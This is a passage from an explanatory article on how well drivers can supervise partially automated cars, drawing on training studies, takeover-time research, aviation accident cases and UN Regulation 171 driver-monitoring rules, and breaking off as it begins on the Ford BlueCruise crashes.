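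Car buyers still receive a manual and sometimes a demonstration. In one survey that Casner and Hutchins cite, about half of the drivers wanted the dealership to teach them about their new car, but researchers found that the quality of dealership training varied greatly. In another survey, 11% of drivers said they would consider napping, reading a newspaper or watching a film while a highway driving system was on.

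Greatbatch, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems*, looked for training that drivers would be willing to use. According to a summary by Safe Home Alabama, their premise was that most drivers neither seek nor receive formal instruction and learn mainly by trial and error. Trial and error works well for learning the controls but badly for learning about dangerous failures, which are rare and may not allow a second try.

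The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety published research on training formats that included a booklet, a video shown on the car's own screen while parked, a live demonstration in the car, and interactive lessons during a drive. The researchers also ran four focus groups with owners of partially automated cars. A lesson built into the car can reach people who buy the car second-hand, which is an advantage over training at the dealership.

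Casner and Hutchins propose minimum standards for what drivers should know: what the automation does and what can disable it, how their own attention is likely to fade, and that they remain responsible for the car. They emphasise general concepts because people borrow and rent cars, and because a software update can change how a familiar car behaves. They also acknowledge that even a system's engineers do not know every situation in which it will fail, so no list of limitations can be complete.

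David Friedman, a former acting head of the US road safety agency, objects that training cannot make up for poor design. He told Axios, in *Drivers don't understand their cars' automated technology*, that many cars seem to make people adapt to the automation, which should have been designed around real people. He added that the law requires pilots to train, whereas drivers' willingness to train will vary. Both points are fair, but better designs in new cars will not help people who keep driving old ones.

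### Trials of driver training

Researchers have found it much easier to improve drivers' knowledge than their behavior. *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding of and Performance* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025) describes two experiments with 60 drivers each. The first compared basic instruction with a version that added questions with feedback and another that added advice about distraction and excessive trust. The second compared videos with lessons in a real car, and also compared demonstrations with practice.

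Every kind of training generally increased the drivers' knowledge. Feedback helped most in the first experiment, and lessons in a car helped more than videos in the second. The drivers then used a simulator that presented situations the automation could not handle reliably. No kind of training significantly improved their decisions about when to switch the system off, and the effects on response time and steering were inconsistent.

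This result is discouraging but limited. All 120 drivers received some training, so the experiments mainly compared different kinds of training and can't show how untrained drivers would have done. The experiments could also have missed a useful difference because each group had only 15 or 20 drivers. But if advice about distraction and trust had a large effect on when drivers intervened, the first experiment should have shown some sign of it.

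Pradhan, Hungund and colleagues (2022) found that training in adaptive cruise control, which manages speed but not steering, improved drivers' knowledge and their awareness of what the system was doing. Text-based training worked better than the alternative. Safe-D's *Driver Training for Automated Vehicle Technology*, a research project summary, reports no difference in knowledge, trust or performance between types of training. Drivers' behaviour and attitudes changed as they gained experience with the system, but their knowledge did not.

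The best evidence that training affects attention comes from *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024). In this simulator study, DeGuzman and Donmez compared drivers who had no training with two trained groups, one taught about the system's limitations and the other about the driver's responsibilities. When nothing in the scene hinted at trouble ahead, the responsibility group took fewer long glances (three seconds or more) at another task than either of the other groups. This matters because long glances away from the road are particularly dangerous.

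However, drivers given responsibility training took over no faster than untrained drivers, and drivers taught about limitations took over more slowly than both groups. Similarly, in a Japanese simulator experiment with 55 drivers new to partial automation, those who learned what the system could do took over faster than those who learned its limitations, but no faster than those who received minimal instruction. Trust rose during the session in all three groups.

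Neither experiment establishes why learning about limitations would slow drivers down, which is a surprising result. Drivers may spend time trying to match what they see to a remembered list, or assume that a situation missing from the list is safe. *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (DeGuzman, 2023) also reports mixed evidence on whether knowing a system's limitations changes how much drivers trust and rely on it. The usual approach of listing everything the car can't do therefore looks like a poor use of a short lesson.

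Practice may add to the benefits of instruction. Wang and colleagues (2026) divided 48 novice drivers, aged 18 to 30, among three training programmes. One was a baseline, one addressed knowledge and attitudes, and one also included practice. The drivers did other tasks while the car drove, so the study is more relevant to conditional automation. Those who had practised looked over a wider area of the scene. The evidence for this effect was borderline (p = 0.049), and it was one of many measured, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

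*Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles* (Shaw, Large and Burnett, 2020) proposes teaching drivers a fixed routine called CHAT ("check, assess and takeover") to counter their loss of attention and awareness. A short routine is easier to remember than a list of limitations, and it suits a planned handover in conditional automation. It is less suitable for a silent failure of partial automation, because the driver has to notice the problem before starting the routine and may not have time to finish it.

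### Professional test operators

People who supervise experimental automated vehicles for a living fall between pilots and ordinary drivers. Their employer can select them, train them, review recordings of their work and dismiss them. But they work in ordinary traffic, often alone, and most have nothing like a pilot's years of preparation.

In 2012, Google let employees from outside its development team use automated cars for the motorway part of their commute. The volunteers signed a promise to pay attention at all times and knew that a camera was recording them. Google still saw some of them stop watching the road, including one who turned round to look for a phone charger in the back while the car was travelling at 65 miles per hour. Their behaviour shows how little an instruction can achieve, even when backed by a signed promise and a camera. They were not professional operators, but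 the operator in Uber's fatal crash was employed to watch the road and was looking at a phone despite a company ban.

Better training might help operators more than a simple instruction does. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Interactive PowerPoint Training to Improve Safety Driver Awareness* describes a low-cost course for people who supervise automation on test vehicles at public transport agencies. The course uses error training, in which trainees learn from their mistakes, to teach them to anticipate and respond to hazards and keep paying attention. A study with federal employees found significant improvements. It would be more useful to know whether operators are still good at anticipating hazards after several months of uneventful shifts.

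No published trial appears to compare trained test operators with ordinary drivers on the same automation failures. Such a trial would measure how much selection and professional training help when an operator is alone in the vehicle. For now, the individual cases suggest that employers still need to check whether trained operators are watching.

### What an hour of instruction could change

An hour is enough to correct some basic misunderstandings. A driver could learn which functions the car has, how to tell when one has switched off, and why to keep watching even when the car is steering well. The trials suggest spending more of the hour on the driver's responsibilities than on a list of limitations. If a closed course or simulator is available, the driver should also practice handling a few varied failures, some of them without warning. Landman's results suggest that this would be better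 practice than repeating one announced failure.

The hour of training probably could not make a driver good at spotting every kind of rare failure, since even pilots with thousands of flight hours struggle to recognise familiar emergencies in unfamiliar forms. It is also unlikely to keep a driver attentive after a year of trouble-free trips. The trials mostly tested drivers soon after training, so they provide little evidence of how long even the modest benefits last.

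The pilots in the skill-loss study had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year. If such a pilot spends eight hours a year in a simulator, they get one hour of training for every 78 hours of flying. A driver who covers 12,000 miles a year at an average of 40 miles per hour drives for 300 hours. An hour of instruction at purchase would have to last for 1,500 hours of driving over five years. Short lessons in the car could refresh that training, perhaps after a software update or when the driver first uses the system on a new kind of road.

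Casner and Hutchins cite research showing that American teenagers who took driving courses crashed about as often as those who didn't. They argue that training people to use automation may work better, because lessons do little to change the aggression and drinking that cause many teenage crashes, whereas a student can quickly see an automated system do something unexpected. Their hope is reasonable, but nobody has yet shown that teaching people about partial automation reduces crashes.

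## How much time pilots and drivers have to take over

Training and attention help only if the supervisor has time to use them. In his 2014 talk *The Human Side of Automation*, Norman said that pilots have several minutes to deal with a problem, while drivers have one or two seconds. That comparison is fair for cruise, but pilots can have only a few seconds in other parts of a flight, and some crews have crashed even though they had minutes to recover.

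### The condition for a successful takeover

The time budget runs from the first sign that a human must act to the last moment at which acting still prevents harm. A takeover succeeds only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time budget

The time to act covers moving the hands or feet to the controls. The time budget excludes the time the vehicle then needs to stop or turn.

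Suppose that a car is travelling at 31 m/s (about 70 mph) when a stopped vehicle comes into view 150 metres ahead. Braking hard on a dry road, at 7 m/s², the car needs

31² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 69 metres

to stop. The car covers the other 81 metres in about 2.6 seconds, and the driver has to notice the vehicle, understand the danger, choose to brake and reach the pedal in that time. A driver who starts braking 0.9 seconds too late will hit the vehicle at about 44 mph. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the car needs 120 metres to stop and the driver has about one second. Steering round the vehicle takes less distance at this speed, but the next lane has to be free.

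Suppose an airliner is cruising at 35,000 feet when its autopilot stops holding altitude, and it starts climbing at 300 feet per minute. In 200 seconds it will reach 36,000 feet, where other aircraft may be flying. An altitude alert typically sounds once the aircraft is 200 or 300 feet off, so even a crew that notices nothing until then has more than two minutes left, and levelling off takes a few seconds. The crew has roughly 75 times as long as the driver to take over. Even if the crew misses the drift altogether, the airliner will collide with something only if another aircraft is in the same place.

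Driving researchers usually count the time budget up to the collision or the point where the automation stops working. By that measure, the driver in the example has 4.8 seconds instead of 2.6. At 31 m/s, a published budget therefore overstates the time left to begin braking by about 2.2 seconds.

### Requested takeovers and silent failures

When a car issues a takeover request, the alert lets the driver know at once to intervene, but the driver still has to work out what is wrong. Conditional automation relies on these requests.

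Under partial automation, the driver also has to catch silent failures, which come without a warning. The only sign is on the road or in the car's movement. The time budget starts when that sign appears, even if the driver is looking away, so a two-second glance at a phone can use up most of the 2.6 seconds.

A driver who is watching also has to realise that the car is not going to respond. At first, a car that has failed to detect a stopped vehicle behaves just like one that is about to brake for it. If the car normally starts braking within a second, a driver who waits that second to find out has 1.6 seconds left.

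### How quickly drivers take over

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 experiments with a total of 4,556 participants. They collected 520 average takeover times, each for one group of drivers in one situation. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

Much of the variation came from urgency. The mean was 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when little was at stake, possibly because drivers with time to spare check their mirrors or adjust their seats first. In direct comparisons, holding a device such as a phone added about 1.3 seconds. Drivers were about a second faster at their second takeover than at their first. Most of the experiments tested the same people repeatedly, so their average times are probably shorter than a driver would need at a first failure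 after months of trouble-free trips.

The mean takeover time was 2.14 seconds for partial automation and 2.80 seconds for higher levels. However, experiments on higher levels more often gave drivers another task and more time to respond, so the difference does not show that drivers handle silent failures better than takeover requests. When researchers compared the same situation with and without a request, drivers took about 0.6 seconds longer without one. The averages also leave out drivers who never reacted, which matters most when there is no request.

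Even an average below the time budget leaves many drivers too slow. Suppose that takeover times in an urgent situation average 2.25 seconds with a standard deviation of one second, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. For the car in the first example, the results would be:

| Distance at which the stopped vehicle appears | Time to collision | Time left to begin braking | Drivers who start too late |
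|---|---|---|---|
| 150 metres | 4.8 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 28% |
| 217 metres | 7 seconds | 4.8 seconds | 2% |
| 310 metres | 10 seconds | 7.8 seconds | 0.1% |

The last figure is probably too optimistic, since a real population includes drivers who have fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to set a safe time budget, because crashes depend on the extreme cases.

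In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied takeover requests that were not prompted by a hazard, such as those a car might make before a motorway exit. In a simulator, 26 drivers either monitored the automation or read a newspaper until the car asked them to take over. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Drivers reading a newspaper took longer, and their times varied more.

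The slowest driver might have been able to act faster, since nobody had a reason to hurry. But the requests to take over came every 30 to 45 seconds, so these drivers had far more reason to expect one than drivers on the road would. Eriksson and Stanton want designers to allow for the whole range of drivers instead of the average. Eriksson also warned that seven seconds' notice of a routine handover could make drivers swerve or brake harshly when there was no danger.

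### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested how drivers respond when automation fails without warning after working well for half an hour. On a test track, 76 drivers supervised a Volvo as it followed another car, which then swerved to reveal a stationary dummy car or a garbage bag. The Volvo did not brake, and 21 of the drivers (28%) hit the object.

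Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, reviewed the recordings to see what each driver did and when. Drivers could see the object briefly from a crest about 11 seconds before they reached it. It reappeared about 60 metres ahead, or three seconds away at the Volvo's top speed of 70 km/h. Stopping from that speed at 7 m/s² takes 27 metres, so drivers then had about 1.7 seconds to start braking. Most of those who avoided the object steered round it, and only six of the 55 braked.

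The drivers who crashed had been looking at the road. All but one of the 76 drivers watched it continuously for the last two seconds. Yet a third of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked. Of the 30 drivers who were required to keep their hands on the wheel, nine crashed (30%), compared with 12 of the other 46 (26%).

Nearly all the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to deal with the object, although the experimenters had warned them that they might have to intervene if an object was in the lane. Of the 46 drivers who reported high trust that the car would cope, 21 crashed, compared with none of the 26 who reported low trust. Drivers gave these ratings after the event, so the outcome may have affected their answers. Some may also have assumed that the researchers would not let them hit anything, which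 would make the crash rate higher than on a real road.

Even so, the experiment shows that watching the road is not enough. These drivers completed the first step, noticing, but failed at the second because they did not understand that they had to intervene. Drivers can't feel through the wheel that the car has failed to detect an obstacle. Keeping their hands on it may be more useful for other faults, such as the car steering the wrong way, because they can feel the wheel turn.

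Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues found a similar gap between seeing and acting in a simulator experiment published in May 2026, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*. They had 48 people drive through a town at 30 mph, sometimes by hand and sometimes with partial automation that let them take their hands off the wheel. In most situations, drivers looked at a pedestrian or an oncoming car just as early in both modes. But when the hazard became real, they acted 0.6 to 1.05 seconds later with automation than without it.

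That delay takes up a large part of the two or three seconds available. The drivers knew the automation could not respond to hazards and met a possible hazard about once a minute, so people using a more capable system on a quiet road may well be slower. However, any real braking or steering switched the automation off, which gave drivers a reason to wait that they did not have when driving by hand. Some of the delay may therefore have been deliberate.

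### Do drivers need ten seconds?

Average takeover times in urgent situations are between two and three seconds, and 55 of the 76 Volvo drivers avoided an object that reappeared three seconds away. Norman wrote in 2016 that a driver takes at least ten seconds to notice an anomaly and figure out what is happening, which is too high as a minimum.

Ten seconds is more reasonable as an allowance for most drivers. Takeover time ends with the first deliberate movement of the wheel or pedal, when the driver may still know little about the surrounding traffic. Liang, Calvert and van Lint reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) and found that researchers recommended allowing drivers 5 to 15 seconds. In the studies they could compare, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to take over, and the recommended allowances left another 6 seconds, for a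 total of about 8.7 seconds, which is not far from Norman's figure. Experiments often give drivers seven seconds, but one early study found that drivers given that long still understood the situation poorly.

More time is not always better, because drivers may mistake a very early takeover request for a false alarm, according to Liang and colleagues. They would like cars to adjust the time budget to the driver and the situation. The car would predict how long the driver will need, perhaps from where they are looking and how heavy the traffic is, and add a buffer. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) proposes a similar rule with a limit on the buffer, based on an experiment that measured the quality of the takeover and how risky it felt.

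The idea is promising for conditional automation if the predictions hold for unusually slow drivers as well as typical ones. It can't help with a silent failure, because the car can't time a takeover request for a problem it hasn't detected.

Norman's larger point still holds after the correction. If a quarter of drivers respond too slowly when a stopped vehicle appears 150 metres ahead, telling all drivers to be ready will not make the system safe.

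### Decisions that pilots make in advance

Aircraft designers also have to assume how quickly a person will react. A 1968 FAA circular on approving autopilots, which the agency has since replaced, used a delay of three seconds in climb, cruise and descent, and one second on a low approach. Test pilots introduced a fault, waited that long after recognising it, then corrected the aircraft. The aircraft had to stay safe in the meantime.

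These delays began only after the pilot had recognised the fault, whereas the driver's 2.6 seconds include the time taken to notice and understand it. Part of the circular's justification for the delays was that at least one pilot was monitoring the autopilot at all times. But the allowance near the ground was one second, far less than the several minutes in the popular comparison.

A rejected take-off has a similar deadline. Before each take-off, the crew works out a decision speed, called V1. If an engine fails before V1, the aircraft can still stop on the runway, but only if the pilot begins to stop it by that speed. At a V1 of 150 knots, the aircraft covers 77 metres every second, so a crew that pauses to discuss the problem may run out of runway.

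Crews deal with this by making most of the decision in the briefing before takeoff, when they agree which problems would make them stop. At low speed they stop for almost anything, but above about 80 or 100 knots they stop only for something serious, such as an engine failure, a fire or an aircraft that may not be able to fly. When the pilot monitoring calls "V1", the captain takes a hand off the thrust levers, which makes a late attempt to stop less likely. If an engine fails after that, the crew takes off and deals with it in the air.

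The briefing lets the crew decide how to respond to an emergency before it happens. This works because the possible failures are few and the crew knows exactly when they will matter. A driver has no equivalent moment to prepare for a stopped vehicle that could appear anywhere on a two-hour trip.

### Alerts that command one action

Collision-avoidance equipment in airliners also reduces the time crews need to understand the situation. It uses radio replies from nearby aircraft to predict a dangerously close pass, and signals the crew to climb or descend about 15 to 35 seconds beforehand, depending on altitude. If both aircraft have the equipment, the units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

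The equipment's designers assumed that a pilot would begin the manoeuvre within five seconds and then climb or descend at about 1,500 feet per minute. If the command comes 25 seconds before the closest point, a pilot who responds on time moves the aircraft about 460 feet. One who takes ten seconds to respond moves it about 340 feet. Pilots practise the response in simulators, and they don't need to find the other aircraft or work out its path before acting. Some newer Airbus aircraft can fly the manoeuvre on autopilot.

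Telling pilots what to do works only if they receive no conflicting instruction. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 were approaching each other over Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and seconds later they received a command to climb from their collision-avoidance equipment. They followed the controller. The 757's crew was also descending, following a command from its own equipment, and the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people aboard. International rules now clearly require pilots to follow the equipment even if a controller tells them otherwise.

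Ground proximity warnings work in the same way, with the command "Pull up". European guidance that appears alongside EASA's *CS 25.1321 Arrangement and visibility* treats such "time-critical warning alerts" as a separate class from ordinary warnings. Crews usually consult a procedure after an ordinary warning, but they would have no time to do so after a time-critical one.

### Landing without a takeover

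In thick fog, a pilot may see the runway only in the last moments before touchdown, too late to take over from a failed autopilot and land by hand. Airliners that land automatically in the worst visibility therefore have two or three autopilot systems working together. If one fails, the rest can complete the landing. Engineers call such a system "fail-operational".

The crew again decides in advance what to do about a fault. If the aircraft loses its backup above a set height, often between 100 and 200 feet, they abandon the approach. Below that height, they let the remaining equipment land the aircraft. An airliner descending at 700 feet per minute takes about 17 seconds to cover the last 200 feet. The designers made sure that a single fault would not require pilots to diagnose it and land without seeing the runway in that time, instead of trying to train them to do so.

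This protection is expensive and covers a narrow task. The runway is fixed, controllers keep other traffic off it, and a radio beam marks the path. After a fault, a car would need to keep driving in much less orderly surroundings.

### The pilot response that Boeing assumed

Aviation's methods for dealing with short deadlines depend on realistic assumptions about people, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when those assumptions are wrong. Its MCAS system operated when the pilots were flying by hand and relied on a single sensor. If the sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. Pilots could reverse the movement with a switch on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

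Boeing had to judge how dangerous it would be if MCAS acted when it shouldn't. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the company assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away the extra force on the controls and, if necessary, carry out a memorised procedure. Based on these assumptions, which followed FAA guidance, Boeing classed the failure as "major", a less serious category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

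Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but the tests reproduced only the movement of the tail. In the real aircraft, a faulty sensor also set off the stall warning and alerts that speed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. The pilots in the accidents therefore had several symptoms to explain, some of which pointed to other problems.

Three crews met this fault:

| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
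|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, October 2018, the flight before the accident | Countered several movements, then switched off the electric trim | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Countered more than 20 movements over about six minutes, but not fully at the end | Crashed, 189 dead |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | Switched off the electric trim with the nose still trimmed down, then apparently switched it back on | Crashed, 157 dead |

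The NTSB concluded that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. Even the first crew, which landed safely, took several activations to find the right procedure, and the problem returned when the captain switched the electric trim back on. That crew's success shows that recovery was possible, but it does not make Boeing's assumption reasonable, because a safety assessment has to cover crews who take longer.

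The failure was mainly in understanding the problem in time. Lion Air 610's crew had minutes, and could undo each stabilizer movement in seconds, but did not connect the movements with the procedure that would have stopped them. Boeing's test had left out most of the alerts and other indications that made this connection hard to make. In *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), which covers autopilots but not MCAS, the FAA had already warned that a combination of failures can be more serious than each one alone, and that clear alerts are especially important in such cases.

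The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA and called for better ways to check assumptions about how pilots respond. Carmakers could also misjudge how drivers respond if they test takeover requests on an empty road, because a real request may come in the rain, with a lorry alongside and a second warning sounding.

### Air France Flight 447

Having more time does not guarantee that a crew will understand the problem. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected while the captain was on a rest break and two co-pilots were at the controls.

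The aircraft was still flying normally, and keeping its existing attitude and power would have been safe, but the pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the pilot flying mostly kept pulling back, the same mistake the Colgan Air captain had made earlier that year. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and did not work out what was happening either. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, and all 228 people aboard died.

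The crew knew at once that the autopilot had disconnected, and the speed readings were wrong for only about a minute. But the warnings were confusing. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computers to accept, and started again when the pilot briefly lowered the nose, so the right action seemed to trigger the warning. The crew also had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

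The useful time was shorter than the total because recovering from a stall takes thousands of feet. Still, the crew had far longer than the few seconds drivers get. In the first seconds, they made a manageable problem much worse. An airline can reduce this risk with a simple first response, such as holding a known attitude and power setting, which gives the crew time to work out what has failed.

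For drivers, the closest equivalent is probably to slow down smoothly in the same lane. This is often a good first response to a confusing situation, but traffic behind may make it dangerous, and it is not enough to avoid an obstacle three seconds away.

### What cars have instead

Automatic emergency braking is the closest equivalent in a car to an autopilot that carries out a collision-avoidance command. It doesn't wait for the driver, so it can help when no human could respond in time. Suppose the driver approaching the stopped vehicle does nothing, and the brakes come on automatically 1.5 seconds before the car would otherwise hit it. Braking at 7 m/s², the car will hit at about 18 m/s instead of 31, with roughly a third of its original energy. Braking earlier could avoid the crash, but would also cause more needless stops for vehicles that were about to move out of the way.

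Emergency braking has to detect the obstacle first. If it uses the same camera and software as the partial automation, it may miss the same lorry, much as one display can mislead two pilots. A radar or a second, independently designed detection system would give better protection, but it would cost more and might cause more false alarms.

Under UN Regulation 157, a car with conditional automation keeps driving while it waits for the driver to respond to a takeover request. If the driver does not respond, the car must start bringing itself to a stop, but normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. It may start at once if the car or the system has a severe fault. At 31 m/s, the car covers 310 metres in those ten seconds. It then needs another 120 metres to stop at 4 m/s², the hardest braking the regulation normally allows for this manoeuvre.

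A driver who takes longer than ten seconds therefore need not crash, because the designers have already decided what the car will do if the driver can't help. In this respect, the ten seconds resemble the height at which an automatic landing continues without its backup. Eriksson and Stanton's slowest driver, at 25.7 seconds, would find the car already stopped or nearly stopped. Stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous, but much less dangerous than leaving a moving car with nobody in control. The regulation also requires the car to respond to an imminent collision itself, since a hazard may appear too late for a takeover request.

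Partial automation has no such guarantee. Some cars slow down or stop if the driver ignores repeated attention warnings, but this doesn't protect against a failure the car hasn't detected. No cockpit procedure solves this problem either, because a decision speed, a commanded climb and a backup autopilot all depend on someone having identified the danger in advance.

A driver can still increase the time budget by slowing down or leaving a longer gap to the vehicle in front. At 25 m/s (56 mph), the car in the first example needs about 45 metres to stop, which leaves 4.2 seconds to begin braking instead of 2.6. With the same spread of takeover times as before, the share of drivers who start too late would fall from 28% to about 5%. Carmakers could give every driver more time by limiting the speed of partial automation based on how far ahead the driver can see.

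## Cameras and alarms that watch the driver

Lower speeds give drivers more time to take over, but that helps only if they are looking at the road. Carmakers check this with a driver monitoring system, usually a small camera near the steering wheel that triggers warnings when the driver looks away. This system is the closest thing a lone driver has to the pilot monitoring in an airline cockpit, and regulators increasingly treat it as the main safeguard for partial automation.

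### How a car judges attention

The oldest method measures torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. Torque is a poor sign of attention because a hand resting lightly on the wheel applies almost none, while a weight hung from the rim applies plenty. Some cars instead have a touch sensor in the rim, which is better at detecting hands but does not detect where the driver is looking.

A camera gives more direct evidence of the driver's attention. It typically uses infrared light, so it works at night and through many sunglasses. The software finds the face, marks points such as the corners of the eyes, and uses their arrangement to calculate which way the head is turned. It then estimates gaze direction from the pupils. To detect drowsiness, it can also measure how much of the time the eyelids are nearly closed.

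A driver can look away without turning their head. Euro NCAP (2024), Europe's car-safety rating programme, calls this a "lizard" movement, as opposed to an "owl" movement, in which the head turns first. Software that tracks only the head will miss most lizard movements. A report published by the European Commission describes a compromise in which the software tracks the eyes when they are visible and the head when they are not, although head position gives only a rough idea of gaze.

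Drivers can be unfit to supervise in other ways. *Survey and synthesis of state of the art in driver monitoring* (Halin, Verly and Van Droogenbroeck, 2021) reviews 56 earlier surveys and groups what researchers try to detect into drowsiness, mental workload, distraction, emotions, and the influence of alcohol or drugs. It points out that automation removes some of the clues to these states. For example, unsteady steering can reveal a drowsy driver, but not when the car is steering itself.

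### How glances become warnings

The software also needs a rule for deciding when the driver has looked away for too long. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes the rule in the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, whose partial automation is called BlueCruise. The system treats drivers as attentive only when they look through the windscreen. It gives a first warning after they have looked elsewhere for five seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road resets the timer.

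Under this rule, a driver could look at a phone for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds, and repeat this for an hour without a warning. The driver would be watching the road 4% of the time. At 70 mph, the car would travel about 150 metres between glances.

A rule that adds up glances would be harder to satisfy. If a car gave a warning whenever the driver had looked away for 10 of the last 30 seconds, the same driver would get one after a little over ten seconds. A driver who spent one second in every three checking the map for a turning would also get one, after half a minute. The designer has to decide how many warnings for map-checking and similar glances drivers will put up with.

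### The warnings that UN Regulation 171 requires

European rules used to require only that the car check for hands on the wheel. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (Mütze, 2024), by an automation specialist at the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, gives the old timings. The first warning could come as late as 15 seconds after the driver let go, an audible warning followed by the 30-second mark, and the system switched off after a minute. A car at 120 km/h travels two kilometres in that minute.

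UN Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024, requires a DCAS to monitor both hands and eyes. It does not apply in the United States or Canada. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the original text, sets the latest time for each warning to a driver who keeps looking away:

| Stage | Latest time after looking away | Distance covered at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Request to look at the road, normally with a sound or vibration | 5 seconds | 155 metres |
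| Stronger request, always with a sound or vibration | 8 seconds | 250 metres |
| Alert telling the driver to take over the steering, or both steering and speed | 13 seconds | 400 metres |
| The car starts bringing itself to a stop | 18 seconds | 560 metres |

A driver who lets go of the wheel must get a request to hold it again within five seconds, or ten if the camera confirms that they are watching the road. If the driver doesn't respond, a stronger request follows within another ten seconds, and the car must begin stopping within ten seconds of that. If a driver lets this happen more than once, the system has to stay off until the next time the car is started. Manufacturers may give the warnings earlier or skip stages.

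Mütze thinks five seconds is too long, citing a 2006 study in which glances away from the road of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. Time budgets also support this criticism, since a driver who has 2.6 seconds to start braking for a stopped vehicle could look away for almost twice that long before the first warning.

However, a shorter limit would not stop a driver from taking many short glances. The regulation lets a look of only 0.2 seconds count as renewed attention, as Ford's system does. It requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short glances but lets them choose the method, such as demanding a longer look at the road. How well the rule works will therefore depend heavily on which methods approval authorities accept.

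### Taking hands off the wheel

The original regulation left its hands-off provisions blank. A first set of amendments filled them in, and the United Nations (2025) notified member countries that these amendments would become binding on 26 September 2025. According to *UN R171* (2024), a page on the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs, they let manufacturers omit the requests to hold the wheel and let cars start manoeuvres by themselves.

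In June 2026, governments adopted a second set of amendments (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). Once they take effect, cars can be approved to start overtaking without the driver's confirmation, with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways and on it elsewhere. The amendments also strengthen driver monitoring. Countries normally have six months to object to such changes, so these could not take effect until about the end of 2026. A separate proposal would extend hands-off driving to "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h.

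GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) reproduces the debate from January 2026. China's representative asked whether anyone had shown that the earlier versions were safe enough before they were expanded. The chair of the drafting group replied that each set of amendments was meant to add new uses, not fix safety problems, which does not answer the question. Norway welcomed the stricter monitoring but worried that hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the car would make partial automation too much like a self-driving system.

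ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) objects that the rules rely on the driver looking ahead, which does not prove that the driver is ready to act. The regulation's introduction also states that driver monitoring cannot directly assess whether a driver is mentally disengaged.

Losing the hands-on check may matter less than ETSC fears when the car fails to detect an obstacle. In the Volvo test-track experiment, drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed about as often as those who didn't have to. But without that check, the camera is the only check on the driver, so a phone held in the wrong place can defeat the whole system.

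### Crashes in Teslas

The NTSB has investigated crashes under partial automation since the one that killed Joshua Brown in 2016. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of Brown's 41-minute trip, but the car detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. When the car warned him, as it did several times, Brown typically put his hands back for a few seconds, which was enough to stop the warning, and then let go again.

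In 2017 the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to find better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged. *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes* (Mütze, 2024) quotes the board's conclusions on two more fatal Tesla crashes that followed. At Mountain View, California, in 2018, Autopilot steered into the area between the motorway and an exit. The driver did not respond, probably because of a phone game and overreliance on the system. At Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, a lorry driver failed to give way, and the Tesla's driver did not react because overreliance had led to inattention.

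The Delray Beach driver turned Autopilot on only about ten seconds before the crash, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last eight. That was too short a time to trigger a warning. An alarm that sounds only after a lapse has continued for a while can't help prevent a crash that happens sooner.

Tesla later added a cabin camera to its driver monitoring. In December 2023 it recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen the warnings. Four months later, the federal road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because crashes had continued.

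### The two BlueCruise crashes

The camera in Ford's hands-free system was supposed to avoid the weaknesses of torque sensing. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es using the system hit stationary vehicles at night, eight days apart, killing three people.

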